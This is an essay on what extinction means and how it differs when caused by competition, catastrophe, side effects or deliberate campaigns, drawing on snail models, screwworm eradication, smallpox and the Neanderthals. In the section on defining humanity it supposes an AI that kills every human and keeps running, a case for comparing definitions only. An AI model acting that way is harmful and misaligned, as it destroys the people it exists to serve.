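# Extinction by natural selection and extinction by deliberate attack

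## What extinction is, and whether its cause is part of the concept

A species is extinct when it has no living members. Most textbooks start by defining a species as a group of organisms that can breed with one another and produce fertile young, though biologists use other definitions for fossils and for organisms that reproduce without sex. Almost every species that has ever lived is now extinct. In *The Role of Extinction in Evolution*, the palaeontologist David Raup (1995) put the average lifetime of a species at about four million years. He thought this figure was too high, because widespread and long-lived species are the most likely to leave fossils.

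Species go extinct in very different ways. Competitors can take so much of the food or space that a population no longer replaces its dead. An asteroid can kill the animals of a whole region, fit and unfit alike. People can wipe out a species unintentionally by clearing its forest for farmland, or they can deliberately kill it off. The end state is the same each time, but the cause may matter to what the word "extinction" means, how a species disappears, how much blame anyone deserves and what risks humanity runs. Meaning comes first, because people who disagree about whether some future event would be the extinction of humanity may only be using the word differently.

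### Natural causes and natural selection

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common from one generation to the next. It happens when individuals in a population differ, parents pass some of those differences on to their young, and some of the inherited differences affect how many young an individual raises. The process has no aim, and nobody has to choose which variants spread.

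Charles Darwin thought that extinction followed almost automatically from natural selection. In the passages of *On the Origin of Species* that Raup gathers, Darwin describes improved forms spreading while older ones dwindle, first in one place and then everywhere. He wrote that "old forms will be supplanted by new and improved forms", and attributed the sudden disappearance of whole groups from the rocks to missing strata. This may be why people commonly assume that any species that died out without human involvement must have been outcompeted.

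The assumption conflates natural causes with natural selection. A natural cause is any cause that doesn't involve humans, while natural selection is one particular process. An asteroid impact is a natural cause, but it need not work by natural selection. If it kills animals regardless of the traits they inherited, no variant gains on any other. The biologist Raymond Tremblay (2026), in *Stochastic extinction*, distinguishes process from pattern. An asteroid's path is not random, but the deaths it causes can be random with respect to body size or way of life. Raup called such a pattern a "field of bullets".

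The fossil evidence on how random the mass extinctions were is mixed. At the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago, more than half of all species disappeared worldwide, including burrowing molluscs, plankton, land plants and dinosaurs. Raup argues that competition could hardly have affected so many kinds of life at once unless they all depended on each other to an incredible degree. Raup and David Jablonski examined 3,514 records of 340 genera (groups of related species) of clams and their relatives from that time. Leaving out one reef-dwelling group, they found that about half the genera died out regardless of where they lived. Of 117 genera of fossil vertebrates in western North America, 50 died out at or near the end of the period, including all 22 genera of dinosaurs. If every genus had faced the same 43% risk, the chance of losing all 22 would have been below one in a hundred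 million. Something about dinosaurs therefore made them vulnerable, though being vulnerable to a catastrophe is different from being outcompeted.

Raup estimates that the five largest mass extinctions account for only about 4% of all extinctions in the last 600 million years, and differences in traits may well have mattered more in the quieter times between them.

Bad luck can also eliminate a group gradually. In an earlier paper, *Extinction*, Raup (1981) tested whether the trilobites, armoured sea animals that dominate the oldest rich fossil beds, could have died out by chance alone. In the model, every species has a fixed chance per million years of splitting into two and an equal chance of dying out. If that rate is λ and a group begins with N species, the probability that the whole group is extinct by time t is (λt / (1 + λt))ᴺ. For 6,000 species and a rate of 0.09 per million years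 over 350 million years, the probability is about 10⁻⁸¹. Either the estimates of ancient diversity are badly wrong or trilobites had some disadvantage. The disadvantage could have been small, since in the same model species lifetimes 14 to 28 percent shorter than normal would account for the loss.

Chance is a much greater threat to a single small population. Tremblay points out that a population that merely holds steady is certain to die out eventually, just from a run of bad years or too many young of one sex. Rare species therefore disappear more often than common ones by chance alone, and *When are extinctions simply bad luck?* notes that this makes it difficult to infer selection from a list of extinct species.

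### Four kinds of cause

For the purpose of comparing extinctions, four kinds of cause are enough.

- Competition and selection: better-reproducing rivals, or a changed environment to which others are better suited, leave a species unable to replace its numbers. When one population disappears because another uses the same resources more effectively, ecologists speak of competitive exclusion.
- Catastrophe: an event such as an impact or an eruption kills regardless of fitness.
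- Side effect: an agent pursuing some other goal causes the extinction, whether or not the agent foresaw it.
- Extermination: an agent destroys a species or group and aims at that result.

Here, an agent is anything that pursues goals, such as a hunter, a government or possibly a machine. Anthropogenic extinction, a common term in conservation, means any extinction that humans cause, whether deliberately or as a side effect.

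Biologists do not keep to this vocabulary. Darwin wrote of ancient animals that modern ones would have "beaten and exterminated", and Raup used "extermination" for everything humans do to other species, including releasing foreign animals that then do the damage. The narrow sense is still worth keeping, as the passenger pigeon of North America shows. There were once billions of these birds. The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh reports in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction* that in 1878 hunters killed more than 50,000 a day for five months. The last pigeon, Martha, died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. Humans hunted the species to extinction, but they killed the birds for profit, and a hunter who lives off pigeons has no reason to want the last one dead. On the definitions above, the extinction was a side effect. The campaign against smallpox is a much clearer case of attempted extermination,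 because its aim was to leave no smallpox in circulation.

The four kinds can overlap, because competition and catastrophe are mechanisms, whereas "side effect" and "extermination" describe what an agent did. Suppose a ship brings rats to an island and they eat the seeds a native bird depends on. The mechanism is competition, but the sailors caused it unintentionally. In such cases, the agent's role determines the classification, so the bird's extinction is a side effect. Causes can also act together, as when hunting and a changing climate both contributed to the extinction of the woolly mammoth.

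Catastrophe also lacks a sharp boundary. Tremblay objects to treating it as a separate class, since a catastrophe is only the far end of the same variation that produces good and bad years. Raup likewise found no gap in the fossil record between ordinary extinctions and mass extinctions, and compared the dividing line to the wind speed at which a storm officially becomes a hurricane. Both are right that there is a continuum, but it covers only events without agents. The line between those events and the acts of an agent is a separate one.

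### Two species that die on the same day

Two species of snail live on neighbouring islands, one on each. On the first island, a rival species arrives on driftwood and grazes the same algae faster, and over some centuries it leaves the native snails too little to eat. On the second, a landowner who wants the snails gone pays collectors to crush every one they find. Both native species go extinct on the same day.

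A biologist who surveys both islands the next day will list both species as extinct without needing to know about driftwood or landowners. To add that somebody exterminated one of them, the biologist has to find out what somebody wanted and did. "Exterminated" includes a kind of cause in its meaning, as "poisoned" does, while "extinct" is like "dead" and includes none.

Odenbaugh compares two definitions of extinction, neither of which mentions causes. A dictionary of ecology applies "extinct" to any group with no member living at present, while the palaeobiologist Michael Hannah ties extinction to the death of the last individual. The definitions differ on dormant life. Researchers have grown fertile plants of the narrow-leafed campion from fruit tissue that lay in Siberian permafrost for 30,000 years. If every other campion had been dead while the fruit was frozen, the species would have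 been extinct during that time by the dictionary's definition but not by Hannah's, because tissue that can still grow has not died.

The same is true of the most detailed analysis in the philosophical literature, Julien Delord's *The nature of extinction* (2007). Delord distinguished three senses of extinction, which the philosopher Leonard Finkelman summarizes in *On the Death of Species*. A species is functionally extinct when it no longer contributes to the processes of its ecosystem. It is demographically extinct when it has no living members, which is what "extinct" means without a qualifier. It is finally extinct when the information needed to produce new members has vanished.

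The three senses give three different answers for the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator from Tasmania. Finkelman (2018), in *Extinction, resolved*, puts its functional extinction no later than 1935, when the wild populations had probably gone. Demographic extinction came on 7 September 1936, with the death of the last captive animal. In the remaining sense the thylacine is not extinct at all, because museums hold preserved young from which geneticists have recovered genetic material. (The labels shift from author to author. In this essay Finkelman calls the loss of information "substantial" extinction and uses "final" for the demographic kind, as does *The ethics of species extinctions*, a review of the philosophical debate.)

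Functional extinction is the loosest of Delord's senses. Some writers call the whitebark pine functionally extinct because its relations with the species around it have changed, though many of the trees still stand. Finkelman's *Of Endlings* applies the term to a lineage that can no longer reproduce, such as the Pinta Island tortoises of the Galápagos once only one male, Lonesome George, was left. Conservation lists make a similar distinction between species that are "extinct in the wild", which survive only in captivity, and those that are "extinct", which have no survivors.

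An agent's intentions can affect which of these conditions a species ends up in. A landowner who wanted the snails gone for good would burn the museum specimens as well. Decay also destroys the genetic information in specimens, but more slowly, with DNA becoming unreadable after roughly 1.5 million years. Each condition can therefore arise with or without an agent. Delord also argues that these senses of extinction show a limit to the comparison with death, because a dead animal stays dead, whereas cloning might one day give a demographically extinct species new members.

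Finkelman would replace the whole set with a single criterion, that a species is extinct if and only if the probability that any observer will encounter it approaches zero. The idea comes from statistical work that estimates extinction dates from the growing time since the last sighting. It works well there but less well for human extinction, because the species and its observers may disappear together. The criterion does not include the cause of extinction.

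In *The Concept of Extinction*, the philosopher Fenner Tanswell (2024) doubts that there is one concept to analyse, and divides actual usage into descriptive, epistemic and declarative concepts. Saying that no thylacine is alive uses the descriptive concept. The epistemic concept concerns how sure anyone can be of that, given how hard people have searched. The declarative concept concerns the official declaration of extinction, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the global list of threatened species, made for the thylacine in 1982. The eastern cougar, last seen in 1938, was not declared extinct until 2018, because it had ranged over far more land and fewer people had looked for it. Such caution can prevent mistakes. Ornithologists had presumed the black-browed babbler extinct after 170 years without a sighting, but researchers found one in Borneo in 2020.

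Tanswell also comes closest to making morality part of the concept, arguing that in many contexts extinction is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Calling a species extinct would then also mean saying that something bad has happened. Conservationists may well use the word this way. But people can regret a loss without blaming anyone for it, and regret fits the snail that starved as well as the snail that collectors crushed. Some philosophers go further. *The ethics of species extinctions* reports that Aitken considers human-caused extinctions conceptually different from the rest, but even on this view, species that die out from other causes are still extinct.

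### Disappearing without dying out

History does matter in one respect to whether a species counts as extinct. Suppose a species of shellfish changes gradually over a million years, until its descendants look so different that palaeontologists give them a new name. No population died out, and every generation had young that resembled their parents. Palaeontologists call the disappearance of the older form pseudoextinction, and Raup wanted to exclude such cases from the data because they are not "death without issue". Excluding them is hard because the older form disappears from the rocks whether its lineage ended or changed. The number of species named can also depend on the fossil record. According to *Evolutionary species and chronospecies*, a set of teaching notes, biologists who can see the connection assign both forms to one evolving species, while those who have only scattered fossils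 may name two.

Under a strict reading of the demographic definition, the older form is extinct because it has no living members. Biologists hesitate to call it extinct because its line continues. So descent matters, and it matters in the same way whether natural selection or deliberate breeding produced the change.

The aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, is a harder case. The last known one died in Poland in 1627. Biologists call it extinct without hesitation because the wild line ended, even though its domesticated descendants live all over the world. Replacement is an even looser notion, in which one species disappears and another takes over its role, whether or not the second descends from the first. Large mammals replaced the dinosaurs in this sense, though they did not descend from them.

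### What "humanity" means

For snails and cattle, these are mostly problems of record-keeping, but for humans they determine whether an event counts as extinction, because writers on the subject disagree about what would go extinct.

The simplest definition of humanity is the biological species, which ends when the last *Homo sapiens* dies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers a wider definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", because the biological concept of a species may not match anything we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much, through evolution or technology, that they could no longer interbreed with people of today, *Homo sapiens* would be pseudoextinct, but humanity in Bostrom's sense would still exist. He thinks such a change need not be a disaster and might be very desirable.

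According to Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who work on the long-term future, add the condition that successors count as human only if their moral status is comparable to ours, so intelligence alone would not be enough. Having comparable moral status means that their interests matter in something like the way ours do.

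The political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She argues against the purely biological definition with three imagined futures in which *Homo sapiens* survives but, she thinks, humanity does not. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild a population. In the second, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In the third, every human life is wretched. She also rejects the wider definitions, because she thinks humanity would not survive if all the humans were gone, even if machines still reasoned, made art and flourished.

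Her argument for including the bodies draws on Bernard Williams. It may make no difference from the point of view of the universe who does the science and writes the music, but it matters to us that our own kind does, because we feel kinship with it. Bostrom could accept that people feel this way and still deny that the feeling determines what "humanity" means. Another awkward result of her definition is that humanity would be extinct under a sufficiently brutal world government, even while billions of people were alive and suffering under it. This is far from what the word means when we say the dodo is extinct. The biological definition is easier to apply, but it implies that humanity survives even when only two doomed people are left.

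Suppose that an AI kills every human being and goes on operating. This is human extinction on the biological definition and on Finneron-Burns's, no matter how cultured the AI is. It is not extinction on Bostrom's definition if the AI counts as intelligent life, because the AI originated on Earth. On Greaves and MacAskill's definition, the answer depends on the AI's moral status. If the AI has no experiences and nothing can go well or badly for it, it presumably fails their test, and humanity is extinct. If its moral status is comparable to ours, humanity continues in the form of the AI.

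We can see what produces these verdicts by changing one thing at a time. In one variation, a natural pandemic does the killing and the AI keeps running. In another, the AI does the killing and then breaks down permanently.

| Definition of humanity | AI kills everyone and survives | Pandemic kills everyone, AI survives | AI kills everyone, then breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |
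| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Not extinct, if the AI is intelligent life | Not extinct, if the AI is intelligent life | Extinct |
| Includes successors of comparable moral status (Greaves and MacAskill, as Torres reports) | Extinct, unless the AI has that status | Extinct, unless the AI has that status | Extinct |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |

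Whether the case counts as extinction depends on the definition and on who is left afterwards. No entry changes if a pandemic replaces the murderous AI, but two change if no AI survives.

An outcome can be unacceptable without being an extinction. Bostrom uses the term "existential catastrophe" for the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and applies it to a future in which a small population ekes out a miserable existence. If an AI killed everyone and then did nothing of value, that could be an existential catastrophe without being an extinction in his sense of the word. The deaths are part of going extinct rather than of being extinct, and they are equally terrible under every definition.

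As Torres warns, the choice of definition has practical consequences. Two people can both say they oppose human extinction even though one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would welcome its replacement by machines. The philosopher Derek Shiller has defended such a replacement, arguing that artificial beings could have much better lives than ours.

The definition of "successor" could still make the cause of extinction relevant. A child who inherits a house is the owner's heir, but a burglar who kills the owner and moves in is not. Someone might likewise count an AI as humanity's successor only if humans willingly handed the world over to it. None of the four definitions contains such a condition. Anyone who added it would also have to decide whether the AI in the pandemic case is a successor, since it killed nobody but nobody chose it as an heir.

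## How competition removes a species and how a deliberate campaign does

Darwin argued in *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection* that living things multiply so fast that every region is already full, so one form can become more common only if others become less so. The less favoured forms dwindle, and a species that has become rare is close to extinction. He saw nothing mysterious in that last step, and compared people who accept that species grow rare but marvel when one vanishes to people who see a man fall ill and, when he dies, suspect "some deed of violence".

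In this account, the winner harms the loser only by living in the same place and using the same resources. Natural selection works within a species and harms other species only indirectly, by producing a stronger competitor. Darwin expected the close relatives of an improved form to suffer most, because they depend on the same food and habitat. He also called the extinction of old forms "the almost inevitable consequence of the production of new forms". Whether an old form dies out depends on how strongly it and the new form compete, and ecologists have a simple model for working this out.

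### When one competitor excludes another

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed the standard equations for competition in the 1920s and early 1930s. Take the island where a newly arrived snail grazes the same algae as the native one. If N₁ is the number of natives and N₂ the number of newcomers, the equations are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂]

Here r is a species' growth rate when it has plenty of room, and K is its carrying capacity, the number the island can support without the other species. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one newcomer holds back the natives compared with one extra native. If it is 0.9, ten newcomers hold back the natives as much as nine extra natives would. The coefficient α₂₁ measures the natives' effect on the newcomers in the same way.

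When the newcomers have filled the island and only a few natives are left, N₂ equals K₂, and the natives grow at a yearly rate of about r₁(1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁). If α₁₂K₂ is larger than K₁, this rate is negative and the natives dwindle. To exclude the natives, the newcomers must also be able to spread while natives are still common, which requires α₂₁K₁ to be smaller than K₂.

Suppose the island can support 1,000 natives or 1,200 newcomers, both coefficients are 0.9, and the natives grow by 10% a year when they have plenty of room. A full population of newcomers takes as much from the natives as 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,080 natives would, which is more than the 1,000 the island can support. When few natives remain, their population therefore shrinks by 0.1 × (1.08 − 1), or 0.8%, a year. The newcomers can increase even among a full population of natives, because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 is below 1,200.

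At 0.8% a year, a population halves about every 87 years. The decline is slightly faster while the natives are still common, because they also crowd one another. If the newcomers promptly fill whatever room the natives leave, the natives take about 260 years to fall from 100 to 10, and another 285 to fall from 10 to one. The equations never reach zero because they allow fractions of a snail, so accidents have to eliminate the last natives. As Tremblay explains, unlucky deaths, unlucky births and the loss of genetic variety make one another worse in a small population, which biologists call an extinction vortex.

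The natives can survive if the newcomers come to prefer slightly different algae, so that their effect on the natives falls to 0.8 while the natives' effect on them stays at 0.9. A full population of newcomers then takes up 960 of the natives' 1,000 places, and a handful of natives will increase by 0.4% a year. The numbers settle at about 143 natives and 1,071 newcomers. Darwin's "almost inevitable" is therefore too strong, because competitors that differ enough in what they use can live side by side indefinitely. Sometimes a head start determines which species survives. If both effects were 1.3, neither species could spread where the other was already established.

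When the two snails coexist, the newcomers number about 130 fewer than they would without the natives. They would gain if the natives disappeared, but the equations include no effort by the newcomers to eliminate them. Each newcomer grazes the same way whether 143 natives are left or one.

### Bad genes or bad luck

Competition accounts for only some natural extinctions. Raup asked whether species die of "bad genes or bad luck" in the 1981 paper on trilobites and again in a book ten years later, where he distinguished three modes of extinction. In a "field of bullets", species die regardless of their traits. In a "fair game", the species that cope best with ordinary life also survive best, as Darwin supposed. In "wanton" extinction, some traits help species survive, but those traits have little to do with how well the species were doing before. Some single-celled planktonic algae, for example,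 form resting spores that can survive a bad season. If dust from an impact blocked the sun for months, the spores could save these species, while a species without spores might die out even if it had been outcompeting them for light and nutrients.

These modes are easier to compare as probabilities. *The expected loss of feature diversity (versus phylogenetic diversity) following rapid extinction* defines a field of bullets as an event in which each species survives independently with the same probability. A more general version gives each species its own probability. Fair games and wanton extinctions both involve unequal chances, so to distinguish them we'd need to know both which species survived and what their traits were good for before the extinction.

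Genes and luck can also work together. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* models each genus as having a fixed "toughness", which is multiplied by a random luck factor at every extinction event, and a genus dies out if the result falls below a threshold. Without luck, the toughest genera always survive, but with a great deal of luck, a genus's past survival doesn't help predict whether it will survive again. The version that combines toughness and luck closely reproduces how survival in the fossil record depends on a genus's age. But toughness here only means the ability to withstand extinction events of any kind, so even the non-random part of the pattern does not show that competitors were responsible.

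Raup concluded that most species die out through bad luck, when they meet stresses that their earlier evolution had not prepared them for and have no time to adapt. The evidence is strongest for mass extinctions, which account for only a small part of all extinctions. It is still uncertain how many of the others were decided by which species were better adapted.

### Breeding a fly out of existence

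No one wants the species gone in any of these modes. By contrast, people have campaigned to eradicate the New World screwworm since the 1950s. It is a fly about the size of a housefly. The female lays her eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, sometimes people, and the maggots eat living flesh. Potter (2026), in *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm*, cites a 1935 government survey that found more than 1.2 million infestations and 180,000 dead livestock in Texas alone.

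According to Baumhover's *A Personal Account of Screwworm Eradication*, Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), in 1937 thought of a way to suppress the screwworm fly. Knipling set out the principle, which entomologists now call the sterile insect technique, in *Possibilities of Insect Control or Eradication* (1955). A factory rears flies by the million and exposes the pupae to gamma rays, which leave the adults able to mate but unable to have offspring. Aircraft scatter the sterile flies over the infested area. A female screwworm generally mates only once, so a wild female that mates with a sterile male will have no young. Official summaries often describe her eggs as unfertilized, but Baumhover, who took part in the campaign, describes embryos that start to develop and die before hatching.

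Knipling's model needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose an area has a million wild females and as many wild males, and that without interference each female would leave one daughter to replace her. If sterile males are as good at finding mates as wild ones, then F wild females and S sterile males will leave F × F/(F + S) females in the next generation. Releasing two million sterile males in every generation has this effect:

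| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Share of matings with sterile males |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 85.7% |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 97.7% |
| 4 | 1,107 | 1,806 | 99.9% |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | | |

The releases stay the same size but become more effective as the wild population shrinks. *Sex or poison?*, a review of genetic pest control, lists this as one of the method's advantages. An insecticide that killed two thirds of the flies in every generation would be just as effective at the start, but would need 13 generations to bring the number below one. Competition, like the insecticide, removes a constant share of the population, so the native snails lose about 0.8% of their number each year whether ten are left or two.

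Real insects can more than replace themselves. If each fertile female leaves R daughters, the wild population falls only when S is more than (R − 1) times F. *Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes* gives an example in which nine million sterile males reduce a population of one million to 500,000, then to 131,580, 9,535, 50 and finally zero. These figures imply that R is 5. With only two million sterile males, the population would have grown to about 1.67 million in the first generation. Two million would have been enough if something else had first cut the wild population below 500,000.

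Weather can help or hinder a deliberate campaign. Baumhover thought that the Florida screwworm campaign, which began in 1957, might have taken three years if it had started after a mild winter instead of a cold one. Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias (2019), in *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*, connect outbreaks in the temperate Southwest to years when monsoon winds carried flies north from Mexico and southern Texas.

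Field results support the idea that releases become more effective over time. On Unguja, the main island of Zanzibar, a campaign released 8.5 million sterile males of one tsetse fly species between 1994 and 1997. *Sterile Insects to Enhance Agricultural Development*, an account of the campaign, reports that sterile males outnumbered wild ones by less than 10 to 1 in the first months and by more than 100 to 1 at the end of 1995. The share of wild females whose pregnancies failed rose from 19% to 72%. Larger releases caused part of this change, so it isn't a clean test of Knipling's arithmetic.

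The technique worked against the screwworm across a continent, though much more slowly than the table suggests. Four generations take about three months in warm weather. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026), USDA declared the United States, except for Texas, free of the fly in 1966. Texas followed in 1982. The campaign then moved south through Mexico and Central America. It stopped at the Darién Gap, the forested strip of land between Panama and Colombia, where the United States and Panama have maintained a barrier by continuously releasing sterile flies.

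### Finding the last cases of a disease

A sterile male tsetse fly looks for females on its own. On Unguja, aircraft spread sterile males evenly over a forest reserve, and traps later showed that they had gathered in the same places as the wild males. Nobody had to know where the last wild flies were. The campaigns against smallpox and rinderpest had no equivalent of the sterile male, so people had to find the last cases.

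Smallpox had weaknesses that made this possible. It infected only humans, most patients had an unmistakable rash, and a single vaccination protected people for years. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, it relied largely on mass vaccination, but the virus could keep circulating among people vaccinators had missed. Health workers increasingly searched for outbreaks, isolated the patients and vaccinated everyone around them. In India in the 1970s, they went house to house with pictures of the rash, and officials raised the reward for reporting a case as cases became rarer.

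The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977. Searches for cases continued for about two more years, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus still exists in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, so a conservation list would class it as extinct in the wild.

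Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and buffalo, shows what can happen when a campaign stops early. Between 1962 and 1976, vaccinators drove it out of most of Africa. Governments then relaxed their efforts, and in the early 1980s the disease spread again from the remaining pockets. The campaign that finally succeeded had to reach herds in remote areas and war zones. Its organizers used a vaccine that could survive for weeks without refrigeration, trained local people to give it, and asked herders where they had last seen the disease.

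Countries also had to stop vaccinating before they could show that rinderpest was gone, because blood tests could not distinguish a vaccinated animal from one that had recovered from the disease. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared rinderpest eradicated in 2011.

### The screwworm's return

The screwworm has also come back from the places where it survived. A small outbreak among deer in the Florida Keys in 2016 ended within months, after the federal government spent about $3.2 million fighting it. The current outbreak is far larger. In 2022, inspectors confirmed 621 cases inside the barrier zone, the most since Panama declared the fly eradicated in 2006. The fly got past the barrier in 2023 and reached southern Mexico in November 2024. On 3 June 2026, USDA confirmed the first US case of the outbreak, in a calf in Zavala County, Texas.

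According to the Congressional Research Service, no government has publicly explained why the barrier failed. USDA has pointed to supply problems at the fly factory and to the number of cattle in Darién, which roughly doubled between 2006 and 2022. Some researchers suspect that the factory's strain had become worse at competing for mates after many generations in captivity. If so, the release figures would have overstated S in Knipling's model, since sterile males have no effect if wild females avoid them.

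The fly is still spreading. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) reported 116 confirmed animal cases in the United States by 6 November, and more than 209,400 in Central America and Mexico by October, along with 2,850 human cases there. *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026) put the US total ten days later at 139, across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. *Deadly Screwworm Spreads Fast With Milder Weather Fueling Resurgence* (Peng and Rosenthal, 2026) attributes much of the autumn surge to milder temperatures and humidity.

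Sterile flies are in short supply. The factory in Panama produces about 100 million a week, but it cannot separate the sexes on that scale, so many are females that do nothing to reduce the wild population. New factories in Mexico and Texas could eventually produce up to another 400 million a week, but at the end of November, Davies (2026) reported in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that the shortage was still hampering the response.

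Even complete success would not make the screwworm extinct, because it is still widespread in South America. Whether it would be right to attempt worldwide eradication is a moral question. The United States and its partners chose instead to maintain a barrier at Darién, so the campaign exterminates regional populations. *The evolution of the sterile insect technique from concept to global application*, a 2026 review, likewise lists the possible results of the technique as suppression, containment, prevention and local eradication.

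### What having an aim changes

The most important differences between the two processes come from the fact that a campaign has organizers who want a particular result.

| | Competition | Deliberate campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Target | None: the winner is using food and space | A chosen population or disease |
| Feedback | Each species' numbers affect the other's growth | Organizers compare results with their goal and change their methods |
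| Last survivors | No special attention, and they may recover if conditions change | Organizers keep up the pressure or search for them |
| Speed | Often centuries when the disadvantage is small | Years or decades, depending on the method and resources |
| Stopping point | None: the winner goes on living as before | Organizers decide that they have succeeded, or give up |

Competing snails respond to each other, with newcomers multiplying as natives decline. People running a campaign can also respond to what they expect to happen. *Confirmed Detections of New World Screwworm*, the public record kept by APHIS, the USDA agency in charge of the US response, lists each infested animal and each trap that has caught a wild fly. A speaker in RFD-TV's *USDA Expands New World Screwworm Surveillance as Cases Rise in Mexico* said that staff release sterile flies beyond the known infestation, in places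 the pest could reach within a few weeks.

Reyes and Barrio (2026), in *A mathematical model for the efficient control of the New World screwworm*, give a formula for this kind of adjustment. They estimate the number of wild flies, which nobody can count directly, from reports of infested animals, and use it to calculate how many sterile males to release next. In their model, eradication takes about 60 to 100 weeks, depending mainly on the fly's biology. This is much slower than Knipling's four generations but far faster than the centuries the snails need.

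A campaign's organizers may also be willing to put great effort into eliminating a few survivors. In the fourth generation of Knipling's example, they release two million males against 1,107 females. A competitor has no reason to do this, because its effort goes into feeding itself and it gains almost nothing from the loss of the last few rivals. A small population may therefore find a refuge from a competitor but not from a campaign, which is also why an adversary that returned to look for human survivors would be so dangerous.

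A deliberate campaign to eliminate a species may fail or take a long time. People have been fighting the screwworm for about seventy years, whereas an asteroid can wipe out many species in a short time without targeting any of them. Organizers can run out of money or lose interest, as they did with rinderpest in the 1970s. They also have to judge when they have finished without seeing the last fly die. USDA has traditionally called an area technically free of screwworm after six months without a detection and officially free after twelve.

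### The Neanderthals

The organizers of the screwworm campaign have left plans, budgets and case reports that show its purpose, but most past extinctions left only bones. The Neanderthals, close relatives of modern humans who lived in Europe and western Asia, disappeared about 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after modern humans began settling in Europe. Researchers have proposed competition, climate, chance, interbreeding and violence as causes, and each explanation has some merit.

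Competition with modern humans is an obvious candidate for the cause of the Neanderthals' extinction, since both groups hunted large animals and used similar shelters. The snail example shows that modern humans need not have been much better competitors. A disadvantage of around 1% a year could empty a region of Neanderthals in less than a thousand years, and archaeologists would struggle to detect such a small difference from tools and bones. The climate was also swinging sharply between cold and milder periods at the time. The main objection to blaming the climate is that Neanderthals had survived earlier ice ages.

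Neanderthals may simply have been too few to survive. They lived in small, scattered groups, and the genome of a woman from the Altai Mountains in Siberia shows that her parents were as closely related as half-siblings. In such groups, inbreeding and a few bad years could have started an extinction vortex even without modern humans. Interbreeding is the best documented of the proposed causes, because most people with ancestry from outside Africa have around 2% Neanderthal DNA, which also means that the Neanderthal lineage didn't entirely die out. But the DNA doesn't show how many Neanderthals joined modern human groups, or whether their own groups would have survived if they had stayed.

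There is little evidence that modern humans violently attacked Neanderthals. One Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq has a rib wound that a light throwing spear could have made. Even if a modern human threw the spear, this would be only one attack. Extermination would require an aim to kill all Neanderthals, or at least all those in a region, and no known site shows evidence of that aim.

*Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* proposes that a cause of extinction that has affected many species repeatedly is more plausible than one that supposedly acted only once. This rule favours climate, chance and competition over a war of extermination. It is less reliable when a new kind of agent appears, because whatever that agent does will have few precedents. The paper also states that explanations of individual extinctions are not strictly testable.

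The cause of an extinction can be hard to identify even in a laboratory. In a long-running experiment, bacteria that could feed on citrate shared flasks with a type that could not, until the second type died out. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* describes a rerun of that part of the experiment and concludes that the cause was probably a random catastrophe, perhaps soap left in a flask or a problem with the water, although it had looked like competitive exclusion. Researchers cannot test explanations for the Neanderthals' extinction by rerunning it.

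Better evidence of how the Neanderthals died out would not fully settle how to classify their extinction. Suppose archaeologists could prove that modern humans took so much of the game that the Neanderthals had more deaths than births. The competition equations would describe this as they describe the snails, but modern humans also had goals. The extinction was a side effect if they only wanted the meat, but at least partly an extermination if some of them hunted the herds to starve their neighbours. Archaeologists could not tell which from the animals' bones, which would look the same in either case.

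## Extinction as a side effect: intention, foresight and the law

When people cause an extinction, they are usually trying to do something else. They clear forests for farmland, hunt animals faster than the animals can breed, and carry rats and goats to islands. These extinctions are all side effects, but someone who knowingly wipes out a species seems more to blame than someone who does so unknowingly, so we need finer distinctions.

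The dodo, a large flightless bird that lived only on Mauritius, is the most famous case. Dutch ships began to stop there in 1598. The philosophy podcast *Overthink* retells the story from Thom van Dooren's book *Flight Ways*. Sailors ate the dodos, but the animals they brought did even more damage. Macaques, pigs, goats, deer and cattle preyed on the birds or competed with them for food, and black rats took their eggs and chicks. The dodo was extinct within a century. Nobody had planned this, and few people at the time thought a whole species could disappear. Georges Cuvier didn't make the scientific case for extinction, using fossil bones, until the end of the 18th century.

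In 1973 the philosopher Richard Sylvan, then called Richard Routley, described whalers hunting the blue whale towards extinction for its oil and meat. Unlike the Dutch sailors, these whalers could know what their hunting was doing to the species. Sylvan noted that the hunting need not be "willful destruction", and argued that an ethics concerned only with harm to humans would have to permit it. The blue whale survived, after the International Whaling Commission banned hunting it in the 1960s.

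### Five states of mind

Suppose a whaling captain kills the last blue whales. How much blame the captain deserves depends partly on what they wanted and knew. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US criminal law, grades guilt by four states of mind. A fifth possibility is that the captain was blamelessly ignorant.

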